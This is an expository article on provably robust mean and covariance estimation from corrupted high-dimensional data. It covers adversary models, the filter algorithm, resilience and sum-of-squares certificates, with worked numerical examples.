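# Robustness and computational tractability: when provable guarantees need assumptions about data

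## What do robustness, tractability and modelling assumptions mean here?

In statistics and machine learning, a method is robust if its results stay close to the truth when part of the data is wrong. It is provably robust if a theorem bounds its error against an adversary, an imagined opponent who may alter the data in any way the theorem permits. Theorists assume an adversary because a bound that holds against deliberate sabotage also holds against a broken sensor or typing errors, as long as the share of bad data stays within the stated limit.

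The subject combines the statistical question of how small the error can be, given the data, with the computer science question of how long it takes to compute an estimate that accurate. Running time hardly matters when each data point has one or two coordinates, but with thousands of them, some of the best robust methods would take too long to be practical. The number of coordinates is called the dimension, written d. *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review of the field (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026), counts robust estimation in high dimensions among the problems with a gap between what the data allow in principle and what known fast algorithms achieve. It also stresses that dimension by itself is rarely the obstacle, because structure in the data can make an otherwise hopeless problem solvable. This is why researchers are interested in modelling assumptions, the stated properties of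 the data on which a theorem depends. A theorem does not apply to real data that lack those properties.

Suppose five measurements of the same length are 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12. Their mean is 10.4 and their median, the middle value, is 10. If someone replaces the 12 with 1,000, the mean jumps to 208 but the median stays at 10. A larger false value would move the mean further, without limit, whereas replacing any single value leaves the median between 10 and 11. Someone would have to replace three of the five values to move the median arbitrarily far.

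*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) gives the theorem behind the example. Suppose an adversary replaces a fraction ε, below one third, of n samples from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. With probability at least 95 per cent, the median then lies within a constant multiple of 1/√n + ε of the true mean. More data shrinks only the 1/√n term. No method can remove the ε term, because an adversary who can replace that fraction of the samples can make one normal distribution look like another whose mean is about ε away.

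### Four ways for data to go wrong

The 1,000 in the example is a false training point, an entry that does not belong in the data the algorithm learns from. Such points occur by accident in biological datasets, and attackers also insert them deliberately, which security researchers call data poisoning. *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane, gives both as reasons for the renewed interest in the field.

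Wrong labels are a narrower fault. A classifier learns from labelled examples, such as scans marked as showing a tumour or not, and here the scans are genuine but some of the labels are wrong. Theorists often treat this as agnostic learning, a model due to Michael Kearns and colleagues. The goal is to find a classifier that does nearly as well as the best one in a given set, without assuming that any classifier in the set fits the labels perfectly.

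An evasion attack happens after training. The training data may be flawless, but the attacker alters the inputs that the trained classifier receives. Xing's *Statistical Theory for Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning* describes the typical case, in which a change that people would not notice flips the predicted label.

The distribution of data can change between training and use without an attacker, though much of learning theory assumes that it stays the same. If a hospital trains a model on its own patients and another hospital with older patients buys it, the model's errors in training may be a poor guide to its errors at the second hospital, even though no record is false. A bound on the fraction of false points is of little use here, because the change can affect every input.

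### What the adversary may do

The standard strong model for false training points is ε-corruption, which Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2021) define in two steps in *Robustness Meets Algorithms*. First, a set of independent samples is drawn from the clean distribution. An adversary then inspects all of them and replaces up to a fraction ε with arbitrary points. With 1,000 samples and ε at 5 per cent, the adversary can replace up to 50, and the algorithm does not know which ones. Even the untouched samples may no longer be independent, because the adversary chose which ones to leave.

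Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber, is weaker than ε-corruption. Each sample comes from the clean distribution D with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from some arbitrary distribution E, so the algorithm sees independent draws from the mixture (1 − ε)D + εE. The adversary can add points but cannot delete any, and must choose E before seeing the sample. In an income survey, a Huber adversary could invent poor households, while an ε-corruption adversary could also remove the richest households that answered.

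Because the ε-corruption adversary is stronger than Huber's, an algorithm that withstands ε-corruption also withstands Huber contamination, up to a small change in ε. Impossibility results carry over in the other direction, from Huber contamination to ε-corruption, which is why *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?* (Hopkins and Li, 2019) states its impossibility results for Huber's adversary.

Some milder models assume that errors follow a known random process, or that every measurement is off by a little and none by much. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* rejects both assumptions as too optimistic for many uses, because the random process is seldom known and a method that survives small errors everywhere may still fail on a few large ones. A compromise is to restrict the form of the false points. In mean-shift contamination, they are drawn from shifted copies of the clean distribution.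 *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) justifies this approach by noting that without some restriction on the outliers, the error cannot shrink to zero, however much data one collects.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

A guarantee needs an assumption about the clean data as well as a limit on the adversary. Suppose ε is 1 per cent, and 99 per cent of the observed numbers are 0 while the other 1 per cent are some huge number M. The clean distribution might put everything at 0, with the adversary supplying every M, in which case the true mean is 0. Or the clean distribution might produce M once in a hundred draws, with the adversary doing nothing, in which case the true mean is M/100. The data look the same in both cases, so any estimate is wrong by at least M/200 in one of them. M can be arbitrarily large, and neither more samples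 nor a faster computer would help.

Hopkins and Li use a mixture argument of this kind to show that robust mean estimation is impossible without conditions on the clean distribution. The textbook chapter proves a more general version. If two distributions differ by at most 2ε in total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event), an adversary who can both delete and insert data can turn either one into the midpoint between them, and nobody can then tell which one the data originally came from. Since total variation distance never exceeds 1, an adversary who controls half the data can make any two distributions look alike, so guarantees of this type require ε below one half.

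An assumption about the clean data limits how large M can be. The distribution that produces M once in a hundred draws has variance of roughly M²/100. If the clean distribution must have variance at most 1, M can be no larger than about 10, and the two candidate means are then only 0.1 apart. In general, this gap is about √ε. A stronger condition limits M further. If the average fourth power of the distance from the mean is at most 1, M cannot be much larger than 3, and the gap falls to about 0.03. The same bound on the average q-th power gives a gap of about ε^(1−1/q). For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the unavoidable error is proportional to ε itself, here about 0.01. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* proves that these are the true limits in one dimension, up to constant factors. Under the variance and fourth-power conditions, discarding the most extreme values at each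 end and averaging the rest reaches these limits.

According to the same chapter, every usable assumption must ensure that removing any small share of the clean distribution, about 2ε, does not move its mean far. If removing some such share shifts the mean by η, no algorithm can guarantee an error below η/2.

Under the definition of robustness in Pascale Gourdeau's thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a classifier must be right at every point an attacker could move an input to. The thesis shows that no learner can meet this standard for any non-trivial class of classifiers without assumptions about the distribution of inputs.

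### What counts as too slow

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input size. For example, sorting n numbers to find their median takes about n log n steps, well under n². The usual contrast is with exponential time, where an algorithm that takes 2^d steps needs more than 10^30 of them at d = 100.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. One NP-hard problem is computing the Tukey median. Each point is scored by the smallest number of data points that a flat boundary through it can leave on one side, and the Tukey median is the point with the highest score. A reduction turns each instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that a fast algorithm for the second would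 solve the first. Researchers have reduced the planted clique problem (finding a group of mutually linked nodes hidden in a random network) to the problem of finding a few informative coordinates in noisy data. Such a proof is conditional. As Maleki and colleagues explain, it shows that a breakthrough on the statistical problem would bring a breakthrough on the older one, which many people have tried and failed to solve.

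Worst-case analysis measures an algorithm's longest running time over all inputs of a given size, while average-case analysis measures its average running time over inputs drawn from a stated probability distribution. The two can differ widely, as they do for the simplex method for linear programming. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed inputs on which the method takes exponential time, yet in practice it routinely solves problems with millions of variables.

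Worst-case analysis also makes an assumption about data, which is that the input is always the one on which the chosen algorithm does worst. That assumption suits cryptography but is an odd description of hospital records or photographs. A branch of computer science therefore works "beyond the worst case", stating properties that realistic inputs plausibly have and proving guarantees for inputs with those properties. For example, dividing points into k groups around k centres is NP-hard under the usual criteria, but for several of them a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best grouping whenever that grouping would remain the best after any stretching of the distances by factors of up to two. Nobody has an easy way to check that a given dataset is stable in this sense. The argument for assuming stability is that a grouping that changed under such small changes to the distances would not have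 meant much anyway.

Robust estimation mixes the two kinds of analysis, because the clean samples are random and an adversary picks the rest. Computer scientists call such inputs semi-random. This limits what hardness results for arbitrary inputs imply about robust estimation. The Tukey median is NP-hard to compute for arbitrary sets of points, but this does not show that estimating the centre of a normal distribution from corrupted samples is hard, because the clean samples are far from arbitrary and another method might exploit that.

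For decades nobody found such a method. Taking the median of each coordinate separately is fast, but errors of ε in each of d coordinates combine to give a total error of ε√d. If ε is 1 per cent and there are 10,000 coordinates, the total error is 1, a hundred times that of the Tukey median. Searching over all directions avoids this accumulation of error but takes exponential time. In 2021, Diakonikolas and colleagues reported that they knew of no moderate-sized dataset with more than six dimensions for which anyone had computed the classical robust estimates.

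### Three adjustable parts

Robust statistics began with the observation that small departures from a model can do surprising damage. In 1960 John Tukey considered a normal distribution with a few values from a wider one mixed in. The standard deviation is the most efficient measure of spread for perfectly normal data, but Stigler (2010) recounts that contamination of 0.8 per cent was enough to cancel its advantage over the mean deviation, the average distance from the mean. Huber began working on robustness in 1961, as he recalls in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (2002). In 1964 he published his contamination model, together with estimators that lie between the mean and the median.

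Statisticians took up running time later, and for a long time they only complained about it. They say that an estimator breaks down when enough false data can push its answer arbitrarily far. Huber used the same term for the slow high-dimensional methods of his day: "We might say they break down by failing to give a timely answer!" He doubted that theorems and proofs would ever deal with the problem.

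A modern guarantee specifies the power of the adversary, the running time, and the assumption about the clean data. The achievable error depends on all three, so provable robustness requires modelling as well as algorithm design. In *Robust learning*, Steinhardt (2018) first works out what any method could achieve, then builds efficient algorithms for data with certain bounded moments (averages of powers of the distance from the mean, like those used earlier to cap M).

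Progress on efficient robust estimation can come from new algorithms without better modelling assumptions. When two groups found the first efficient robust estimators for high dimensions in 2016, the algorithm that came closest to the Tukey median's accuracy worked under the same assumptions as the Tukey median, with normal clean data and an adversary who could replace points at will. Relaxing one requirement also doesn't always make the others easier to meet. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) studies how to fit a linear formula when the adversary must choose the errors without regard to the inputs. This restriction makes the problem easy if running time doesn't matter, but the paper still finds that requiring an efficient algorithm makes it substantially harder.

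## How can an average be estimated efficiently when part of the data is false?

Until 2016, every known method for estimating the mean of corrupted high-dimensional data was either slow or inaccurate. The Tukey median is accurate but NP-hard to compute. Kamath cites a theorem that if the clean data are normal with variance 1 in every direction and ε is below one quarter, the median's error is at most a constant multiple of √(d/n) + ε. As in one dimension, more data shrinks only the first term. No method can improve on either term by more than a constant factor.

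Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, show that the exponential search over directions also reaches an error of order ε. With 2^d directions, 50 coordinates would require about 10^15 one-dimensional medians. In 1997, Huber asked for robust methods that could handle a regression on a 2,000 by 50 table, which he thought ruled out all the proposals that were recent at the time.

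The coordinate-wise median is fast to compute, but its error can reach order ε√d. Two other fast methods, the geometric median and distance pruning, do no better. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data points. Distance pruning discards every point far from the bulk of the data and averages the rest.

### False points at an ordinary distance

Suppose each clean data point has 400 coordinates, all independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. An adversary replaces 5 per cent of the points with copies of (1, 1, ..., 1). A value of 1 is unremarkable in any single coordinate because it is only one standard deviation from the mean.

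The false points are at distance √400 = 20 from the true mean. Clean points are about as far away, because the squared distance of a clean point is the sum of 400 squares that average 1 each. Nearly all clean points lie in a thin shell between 18 and 22 from the mean. The adversary has put the false points in that shell, so any pruning rule strict enough to remove them would also remove a large share of the clean data.

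The false points shift the mean by 1.0, which is 5 per cent of the way towards them. The median of each coordinate moves by only 0.066, but across 400 coordinates these errors combine to about 1.3, which is worse than the plain average. The geometric median moves by about 1.05. Removing the points farthest from the coordinate-wise median would not help either, because that median has moved towards the false points. They are now 18.7 away from it, closer than a typical clean point is.

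Identical false points would be easy to spot, so the adversary can scatter them in the other 399 directions. If each has a component of about 14 along the original direction and a scattered component of about 14, it is still at distance 20, and together the false points still move the mean by 0.7.

### Why moving the mean raises the variance

The false points do, however, increase the variance in the direction from the true mean towards them. The variance in a direction is the variance of the points' positions along a line in that direction. Here the clean positions are spread around 0 with variance 1, and the false ones are all at 20. The variance of the whole set is 0.95 × 1 for the spread within the clean group, plus 0.05 × 0.95 × 20² for the separation between the two groups. The total is 19.95, compared with about 1 for clean data.

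The adversary cannot shift the mean without also adding variance. Suppose that a fraction ε of the points is false and that these points move the mean by Δ. Along the direction of the shift, the false points must lie Δ/ε from the true mean on average, because they make up only a fraction ε of the data. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the false points add at least ε × (Δ/ε)² = Δ²/ε to the average squared distance in that direction. In the example, this is 1²/0.05, or 20. Doubling the shift requires four times as much extra variance.

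Conversely, if the largest variance in any direction exceeds the value it should have by only λ, the false points have moved the mean by at most about √(ελ). Small variance in every direction therefore guarantees that the mean is accurate, even if nobody knows which points are false.

Some false points will escape detection, but they do little damage. An adversary could place them in random directions at distance 20, where they would be very hard to tell from clean points. If 8,000 of 160,000 samples were false, their effects on the mean would nearly cancel, and it would move by about 0.01. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, the algorithm only has to find outliers that push the mean in roughly the same direction.

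The argument so far ignores the clean points that the adversary removed. Diakonikolas and Kane account for them with a property called stability. A clean sample is (ε, δ)-stable if, after deleting any fraction ε of it, the mean of the rest is within δ of the true mean and the variance in every direction is within δ²/ε of 1. They prove that if the clean sample is stable and the largest variance in any direction after corruption is at most 1 + λ, the mean of the corrupted sample is within a constant multiple of δ + √(ελ) of the true mean. A large enough sample from a normal distribution is stable with high probability. The same is true of many other distributions, so the method does not depend on exact normality.

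### The filter algorithm

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, turned this observation into the first efficient algorithms whose error does not grow with the dimension. The faster of their two methods is the filter:

1. Compute the mean of the points and their covariance matrix, a d × d table that determines the variance in every direction.
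2. Find the direction of largest variance. This is the leading eigenvector of the matrix, and standard software finds it quickly.
3. If the variance in that direction is close to what the assumption about the clean data allows, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction, remove the points beyond some threshold, and go back to step 1.

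With 160,000 samples in the example, the first pass finds the direction of (1, 1, ..., 1), along which the variance is near 20. The false points lie 19 from the current mean along this direction, while clean points hardly ever lie more than 6 away. Removing points more than 10 away eliminates all 8,000 false points and no clean ones. On the second pass the largest variance is about 1.1, which is normal sampling variation for this many points, so the algorithm stops. The error falls from 1.0 to about 0.05, roughly what the clean data alone would give.

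A more careful adversary would put the false points closer in, where they overlap with the clean ones, so the choice of threshold matters. For normal data, the filter compares the number of points beyond each possible threshold with the number expected from a normal distribution. If 5 per cent of the points lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, where a normal distribution has 0.3 per cent, most of those points must be false. Diakonikolas and Kane look for a threshold beyond which the number of points is more than four times their bound for clean data. They prove that one exists whenever the variance is too large, because tails of normal size could not produce the excess variance.

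Fewer than a third of the points the filter removes in this way are clean, so it discards more than twice as many false points as clean ones. Each pass leaves a cleaner set, and the process must end because the false points run out.

Clean data with bounded covariance need a different removal rule, because a bound on the variance doesn't determine how many points to expect at each distance. One algorithm removes points at random. It scores the most extreme points by their squared distance from the mean along the suspicious direction, gives the others a score of zero, and removes each point with probability proportional to its score. When the variance is too large, the false points account for at least half of the total score, so on average each pass removes at least as many false points as clean ones. Each pass always removes the point with the highest score, so the algorithm runs for at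 most n passes. Diakonikolas and Kane show that, with probability at least two thirds, the algorithm removes at most a small multiple of εn clean points in total.

An adversary can also use some of the false points as decoys, so that the variance is largest in a direction where the mean hasn't moved. Suppose a tenth of the false points lie at distance 20 along the first coordinate axis, half on each side of the mean, and the rest lie together at distance 5 along the second axis. The first group doesn't move the mean, but it raises the variance along the first axis to about 3. The second group moves the mean by about 0.2 but raises the variance along the second axis only to about 2. The filter therefore needs an extra pass. It first removes the decoys, which are also false points, and on the next pass the second axis has the largest variance.

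### How much error remains

The final error depends on how precisely the assumption fixes the variance of the clean data. Under bounded covariance, the clean variance in a given direction could be anything from 0 to 1. If it is 0.2, false points can raise it to 1 without violating the assumption. The undetectable excess λ is therefore a constant, and √(ελ) becomes a constant multiple of √ε. Kamath gives the full bound as √(d/n) + √ε, up to a constant. The earlier example with the rare large value M showed that no method can do better than order √ε under this assumption, even in one dimension with unlimited time. Efficient algorithms therefore reach the information-theoretic limit for bounded covariance, up to a constant factor.

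For normal data with identity covariance (variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between coordinates), the filter can be much stricter. Deleting a fraction ε of a normal sample changes its variance in any direction by at most about ε log(1/ε), so a larger excess is a sign of false points. Replacing λ with this value gives an error of order ε√log(1/ε). Ignoring constants, at ε = 5 per cent, √ε is 0.22 and ε√log(1/ε) is 0.087. At 1 per cent, they are 0.10 and 0.021. Assumptions of intermediate strength, such as bounds on higher moments, give intermediate rates when the covariance is known.

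The same bound holds for any subgaussian distribution with identity covariance, and it is the best possible for that class. For exactly normal data, the Tukey median has a slightly smaller error, of order ε with no logarithmic factor. The difference comes mainly from deletions. If the adversary removes the highest 5 per cent of the clean values in one direction, the variance falls to about 0.81, which leaves room to add false values on the low side. Placing these about 2.3 below the true mean brings the variance back to exactly 1 and shifts the mean by 0.22, four times ε, but shifts the median by only 0.13. A test based on variance alone cannot detect this change. When the adversary can add points but not delete any, a more elaborate filter achieves an error of order ε in polynomial time, as Diakonikolas and Kane report.

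All of these guarantees require the algorithm to know roughly what variance to expect. Kamath notes that not knowing the amount of corruption, ε, usually matters little, except when the covariance is also unknown. In that case, a large variance could come from false points or from the clean data itself.

Because the filter relies on a known variance, it can discard genuine data. Suppose 5 per cent of a population really does have the values (1, 1, ..., 1), and nobody has tampered with the data. The filter would remove these people and return the mean of the majority, which is 1.0 away from the mean of the whole population. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes a variance of 1 and the clean data here have variance 20 in one direction. The filter treats the minority as false only because of that assumption, and it runs the same way whether or not the assumption holds,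 so the user gets no warning.

### Weighting points instead of removing them

The second method of Diakonikolas and colleagues keeps every point and assigns it a weight. The weights add up to 1, and none may exceed 1/((1 − ε)n), so the algorithm cannot ignore more than a fraction ε of the data. It looks for weights that make the weighted variance close to 1 in every direction. Equal weights on the surviving clean points have this property, so a solution exists. By the same variance argument, any solution gives an accurate weighted mean.

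Finding acceptable weights would be a standard problem if the true mean μ were known. The average squared distance from a fixed point is a linear function of the weights, so the acceptable weights would form a convex set, one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its members. Efficient algorithms can search such sets. But the definition of this set involves μ, which the algorithm is supposed to estimate.

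The solution uses a separation oracle, a subroutine that checks a proposed set of weights. It either accepts the proposal or returns a linear inequality that the proposal violates and all acceptable weights satisfy. The ellipsoid algorithm, a classical method of convex optimisation, uses these inequalities to shrink the region that can contain a solution, and it needs no other description of the acceptable weights.

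An approximate oracle does not need to know μ. Suppose the weighted variance in some direction is 1 + λ, with λ clearly too large. The oracle measures squared distances along that direction from the current weighted mean instead of from μ. By the variance argument, the weighted mean is off by at most about √(ελ), which changes the average squared distance of the clean points by only about ελ. For small ε this is far less than λ, so good weights still give an average squared distance close to 1, while the current weights give 1 + λ. The linear inequality separating them is therefore valid.

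This approach needs only stability, while the basic filter also needs a condition on the tails. It can also accommodate further constraints on the weights. However, the ellipsoid algorithm it uses is slow in practice, even though it runs in polynomial time, so most users prefer some version of the filter.

### Halving the dimension

Lai, Rao and Vempala independently found another efficient algorithm in the same year, described in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (2016). It first discards or down-weights extreme points, which limits the total variance across all directions. It then splits the directions into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. False data cannot shift the mean far in the low-variance half. A large shift would make the variances there large, and the variances in the other half would be at least as large, so the total would exceed the limit. The ordinary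 mean is therefore accurate in the low-variance half, and the algorithm repeats the procedure on the other half until one dimension is left, where it takes the median.

With 400 coordinates this takes eight or nine rounds. Each round adds an error in directions perpendicular to all the others, so the squares of the errors add up, which produces the factor of √log d in the algorithm's error bound. At d = 400 this factor is about 2.4, compared with 20 for √d. Decoys don't mislead the algorithm, because it never relies on a single direction.

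Lai and colleagues' bound is weaker than the filter's for normal data, but it applies to a wider class of distributions. If the clean data have bounded fourth moments and the same variance in every direction, the error is of order ε^(3/4) × √log d, within a factor of √log d of the best possible. They also reported that their code handled 5,000 samples with 500 coordinates in a couple of seconds on a laptop.

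Diakonikolas and colleagues later compared the filter with Lai and colleagues' algorithm, pruning and the geometric median on synthetic normal data with up to 400 coordinates and 10 per cent false points. As the dimension rose, the filter's error stayed about constant and that of Lai and colleagues' algorithm grew very slightly. The errors of pruning and the geometric median were much larger. In this experiment, the constants hidden in the theorems were not large enough to make the two algorithms useless. The experimenters chose the false points themselves and used clean data that met the assumption exactly, so the results do not show how the algorithms would perform against a cleverer adversary or on clean data that met the assumption only approximately.

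### When the covariance is unknown too

Few real datasets have variance 1 in every direction. For normal data with an arbitrary unknown covariance, Diakonikolas and colleagues estimate the covariance first and then the mean. They start by pairing the samples and subtracting one from the other in each pair. The differences have mean zero and twice the original covariance, and at most about a 2ε fraction of them involve a false point.

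When the mean is zero, each entry of the covariance matrix is the average product of two coordinates. Estimating the covariance is therefore another mean estimation problem, in which each data point is the list of all d² products of its coordinates. Filtering these lists requires an estimate of how much the products of clean data vary, which depends on unknown fourth moments. If the clean data are normal, these fourth moments are a fixed function of the covariance. The algorithm can therefore start with a rough estimate of the covariance, use it to calculate how much variation to allow, filter, and repeat with a better estimate. Finally, it uses the result to rescale the original data so that their covariance is close to the identity, and runs the mean algorithm on them.

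The result is an estimate of the whole distribution. In the current version, the total variation distance between the estimated and true normal distributions is of order ε log(1/ε), slightly worse than the rate for the mean alone when the covariance is known. The first version had an error of order ε log^(3/2)(1/ε) and needed about d³/ε² samples. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reduced the number of samples to about d²/ε², which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. For 400 coordinates and ε = 5 per cent, this reduces the requirement from about 26 billion samples to 64 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Estimating only the mean, with known covariance, takes about d/ε² samples, or 160,000 in this example.

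The 2016 algorithms use similar techniques for some distributions that are not normal, including lists of independent yes-or-no variables and mixtures of a fixed number of normal distributions that each have equal variance in every direction. The error for such mixtures is of order √ε, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the number of components.

### Faster algorithms

The early robust algorithms run in polynomial time but can still be slow. For a constant fraction of false points, they take time proportional to at least nd², up to logarithmic factors, while reading the data takes time nd. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, 2018) reduced the running time to nd multiplied by logarithmic factors and a fixed power of 1/ε. The algorithm works with a guess for the mean and updates it. Measuring variance around a fixed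 guess makes the search for good weights convex, and the resulting problems have a structure that allows very fast approximate solutions.

Many later methods adjust the weights directly in small steps, reducing the largest weighted variance each time. Because the problem is not convex, they could get stuck before reaching the best weights. Researchers have shown that when ε is below one third, every point where they could get stuck still gives an accurate estimate, but above one third they can get stuck arbitrarily far from the best weights.

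*The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) analyses four methods of this type. Each step computes the direction of largest variance only once. One of the four methods also solves a subproblem that takes more computation, but it needs fewer steps. The error bounds replace the dimension with the effective rank, which is the sum of the variances of all coordinates divided by the largest variance in any direction. If one coordinate has variance 1 and the other 399 have variance 0.01, the effective rank is about 5, and the sampling error is that of a five-dimensional problem.

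Their methods also adapt to the tails of the clean data. Earlier algorithms of this kind typically required the user to specify which moments were bounded and by how much. The new ones reach the optimal rate without this information if the covariance is known, or if the variance is the same in every direction, even if its size is unknown. But for a general unknown covariance, the error bound of Oliveira and colleagues still includes a term of order √ε, however light the tails of the clean data are.

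## Which further properties of the clean data allow smaller error in polynomial time?

If the clean data have lighter tails than bounded covariance guarantees, an error below order √ε is possible in principle. But when the covariance is unknown, an algorithm that uses only the variance cannot benefit from the lighter tails.

In the earlier case, the clean variance in one direction is 0.2, but the assumption allows 1. Suppose the clean values are normal and an adversary who controls 1 per cent of the points puts them all at distance 9 from the true mean. This moves the mean by 0.09 and raises the total variance to 1.0, which the assumption allows. But it also raises the average fourth power of the distance from the mean above 60, compared with 3 for a normal distribution with variance 1. If an algorithm could enforce a limit of 3 in every direction, the adversary would have to move the false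 points in to a distance of about 4, where they shift the mean by only 0.04.

### Resilience

*Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) identified a simple property of the clean data that makes accurate estimation possible. A set of points is (σ, ε)-resilient around a point μ if every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of the points has a mean within σ of μ. Resilience restricts only the means of these subsets, while stability, the condition behind the filter, also restricts their variance.

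Suppose a fraction 1 − ε of the observed points are clean and form a resilient set. An algorithm with unlimited time can search for any resilient subset of that size and return its mean. The search must succeed, because the clean points themselves are such a subset. It may return a different subset, but each of the two leaves out only εn of the n observed points, so they have at least (1 − 2ε)n points in common. By resilience, the mean of these common points is within σ of the centre of each set, and the two centres are therefore at most 2σ apart. (The sets must be resilient to losing a fraction ε/(1 − ε) of their points, slightly more than ε.)

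The drawback is the number of subsets. If 50 of 1,000 points are false, there are about 10^85 ways to choose which 50 to leave out.

Bounded q-th moments imply resilience. Suppose the average q-th power of the distance from the mean is at most 1 in every direction, and consider a fraction ε of the points whose average distance from the mean along some direction is t. These points contribute at least εt^q to the average q-th power, so t is at most ε^(−1/q). They contribute εt to the mean, so deleting them moves it by at most about ε^(1−1/q). This bound is the same in every direction, so it does not depend on the dimension. It matches, up to a constant factor, the unavoidable error in the earlier example with the rare large value M.

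A subgaussian distribution has bounded moments of every order q, and the bound on the distance grows like √q. The error is then at most of order √q × ε^(1−1/q) for every q, and choosing q near log(1/ε) gives an error of order ε√log(1/ε). Log-concave distributions can have heavier tails, so the bound grows like q, and the same choice gives ε log(1/ε).

Steinhardt and colleagues proved that if a set is resilient, in the sense that deleting up to half of its points never moves its mean by more than σ, then it contains a subset of at least half its points whose variance in every direction is at most a constant multiple of σ². The constant does not depend on the dimension, but the corresponding statement for third moments is false. An algorithm based on variance can therefore work with resilient data, but its error is still of order √ε. In 2019 Hopkins and Li knew of no polynomial-time algorithm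 that achieved smaller error by assuming only resilience or bounded moments.

### Bounding a moment in every direction

A direction is a list v of d numbers whose squares add up to 1. A centred data point x has position ⟨x, v⟩ = x₁v₁ + ... + x_d v_d along v. The variance in direction v is the average of ⟨x, v⟩² over the data, which is a quadratic polynomial in the entries of v. The largest variance in any direction is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which the filter already computes.

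The average of ⟨x, v⟩⁴ has degree 4 in v, and no similar calculation finds its maximum. For example, four equally likely points at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) have variance 1 in every direction. Their average fourth power is 1 along either axis but 2 along a diagonal, where ⟨x, v⟩ is ±√2 for half the points and 0 for the other half. In two dimensions one can try a fine grid of directions, but in 400 dimensions the grid would be far too large to search.

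Probably no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the largest fourth moment of every distribution, even to within a constant factor. *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* (Storozhenko, 2026) cites a proof of this that assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve.

When the covariance is known to be the identity, the filter avoids this problem and achieves error below √ε by checking only variances. For broad classes of distributions with unknown covariance, however, the algorithms that achieve error below √ε do so by bounding higher moments, and they need clean data for which such a bound is easy to verify.

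### Sums of squares

One way to prove that a polynomial is never negative is to write it as a sum of squares. For the four corner points, write the direction as v = (a, b). The average fourth power is

a⁴ + 6a²b² + b⁴.

To show that it never exceeds 2 when a² + b² = 1, subtract it from 2(a² + b²)²:

2(a² + b²)² − (a⁴ + 6a²b² + b⁴) = a⁴ − 2a²b² + b⁴ = (a² − b²)².

The right-hand side is a square, so it cannot be negative, and the bound holds in every direction. We can verify this by multiplying out the brackets, without checking individual directions.

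The same approach works in any dimension. If a point x has d independent coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, then 3(v₁² + ... + v_d²)² minus the average of (v₁x₁ + ... + v_dx_d)⁴ equals 2(v₁⁴ + ... + v_d⁴). This is a sum of squares, so the fourth moment is at most 3 in every direction v of length 1.

For an even number q, a distribution has certifiably bounded q-th moments if, for some constant B, the polynomial B^q × (v₁² + ... + v_d²)^(q/2) minus the average of ⟨x, v⟩^q is a sum of squares. Such a certificate exists for every true bound when q = 2, but not always for higher q, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. One example is x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y².

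A computer can search for a certificate efficiently when q is fixed. It lists all products of q/2 entries of v and looks for a table of coefficients, one for each pair of products, that reproduces the polynomial and has no negative eigenvalues. This search is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard methods solve in polynomial time.

### Searching for a clean sample

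Kothari and Steurer (2017), in *Outlier-robust moment-estimation via sum-of-squares*, built an estimator on these certificates. Given n corrupted points, their algorithm looks for n candidate points that satisfy two conditions:

1. The candidate sample agrees with the observed data in all but a fraction ε of positions.
2. The q-th moments of the candidate sample have a sum-of-squares certificate.

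The original clean sample, including the points the adversary replaced, satisfies both conditions if it is large enough and comes from a distribution with certifiably bounded moments. A solution therefore exists. The algorithm may find a different solution, with invented values in some positions, but the mean of that solution must still be accurate.

The reason is again that the true sample and the candidate overlap. Each differs from the observed data in at most εn positions, so they differ from each other in at most 2εn. Only those positions contribute to the difference between their means. In a sample whose q-th moments are at most 1, a fraction 2ε of the points can shift the mean by at most (2ε)^(1−1/q). This applies to both samples, so their means differ by at most about 2(2ε)^(1−1/q). At ε = 1 per cent, this bound is 0.28 for q = 2 and 0.11 for q = 4.

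Trying every candidate sample would take exponential time, so the algorithm solves a relaxed version of the problem. It computes a table of numbers that stand in for the averages of low-degree polynomials over a random choice of valid candidates. The numbers must satisfy conditions that a semidefinite program can impose, for example that the average of a square is never negative, but they need not come from an actual random choice. Any argument that uses only these conditions also holds for the table. Kothari and Steurer showed that the overlap argument can be written using only these conditions, so the average candidate mean, which the algorithm reads from the table, is close to the true mean.

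The search needs the certificate because a moment bound must hold in every direction, and the program cannot test infinitely many directions for each candidate. The certificate turns the bound into an equation between polynomials, and the program can treat the coefficients of the squares as further unknowns.

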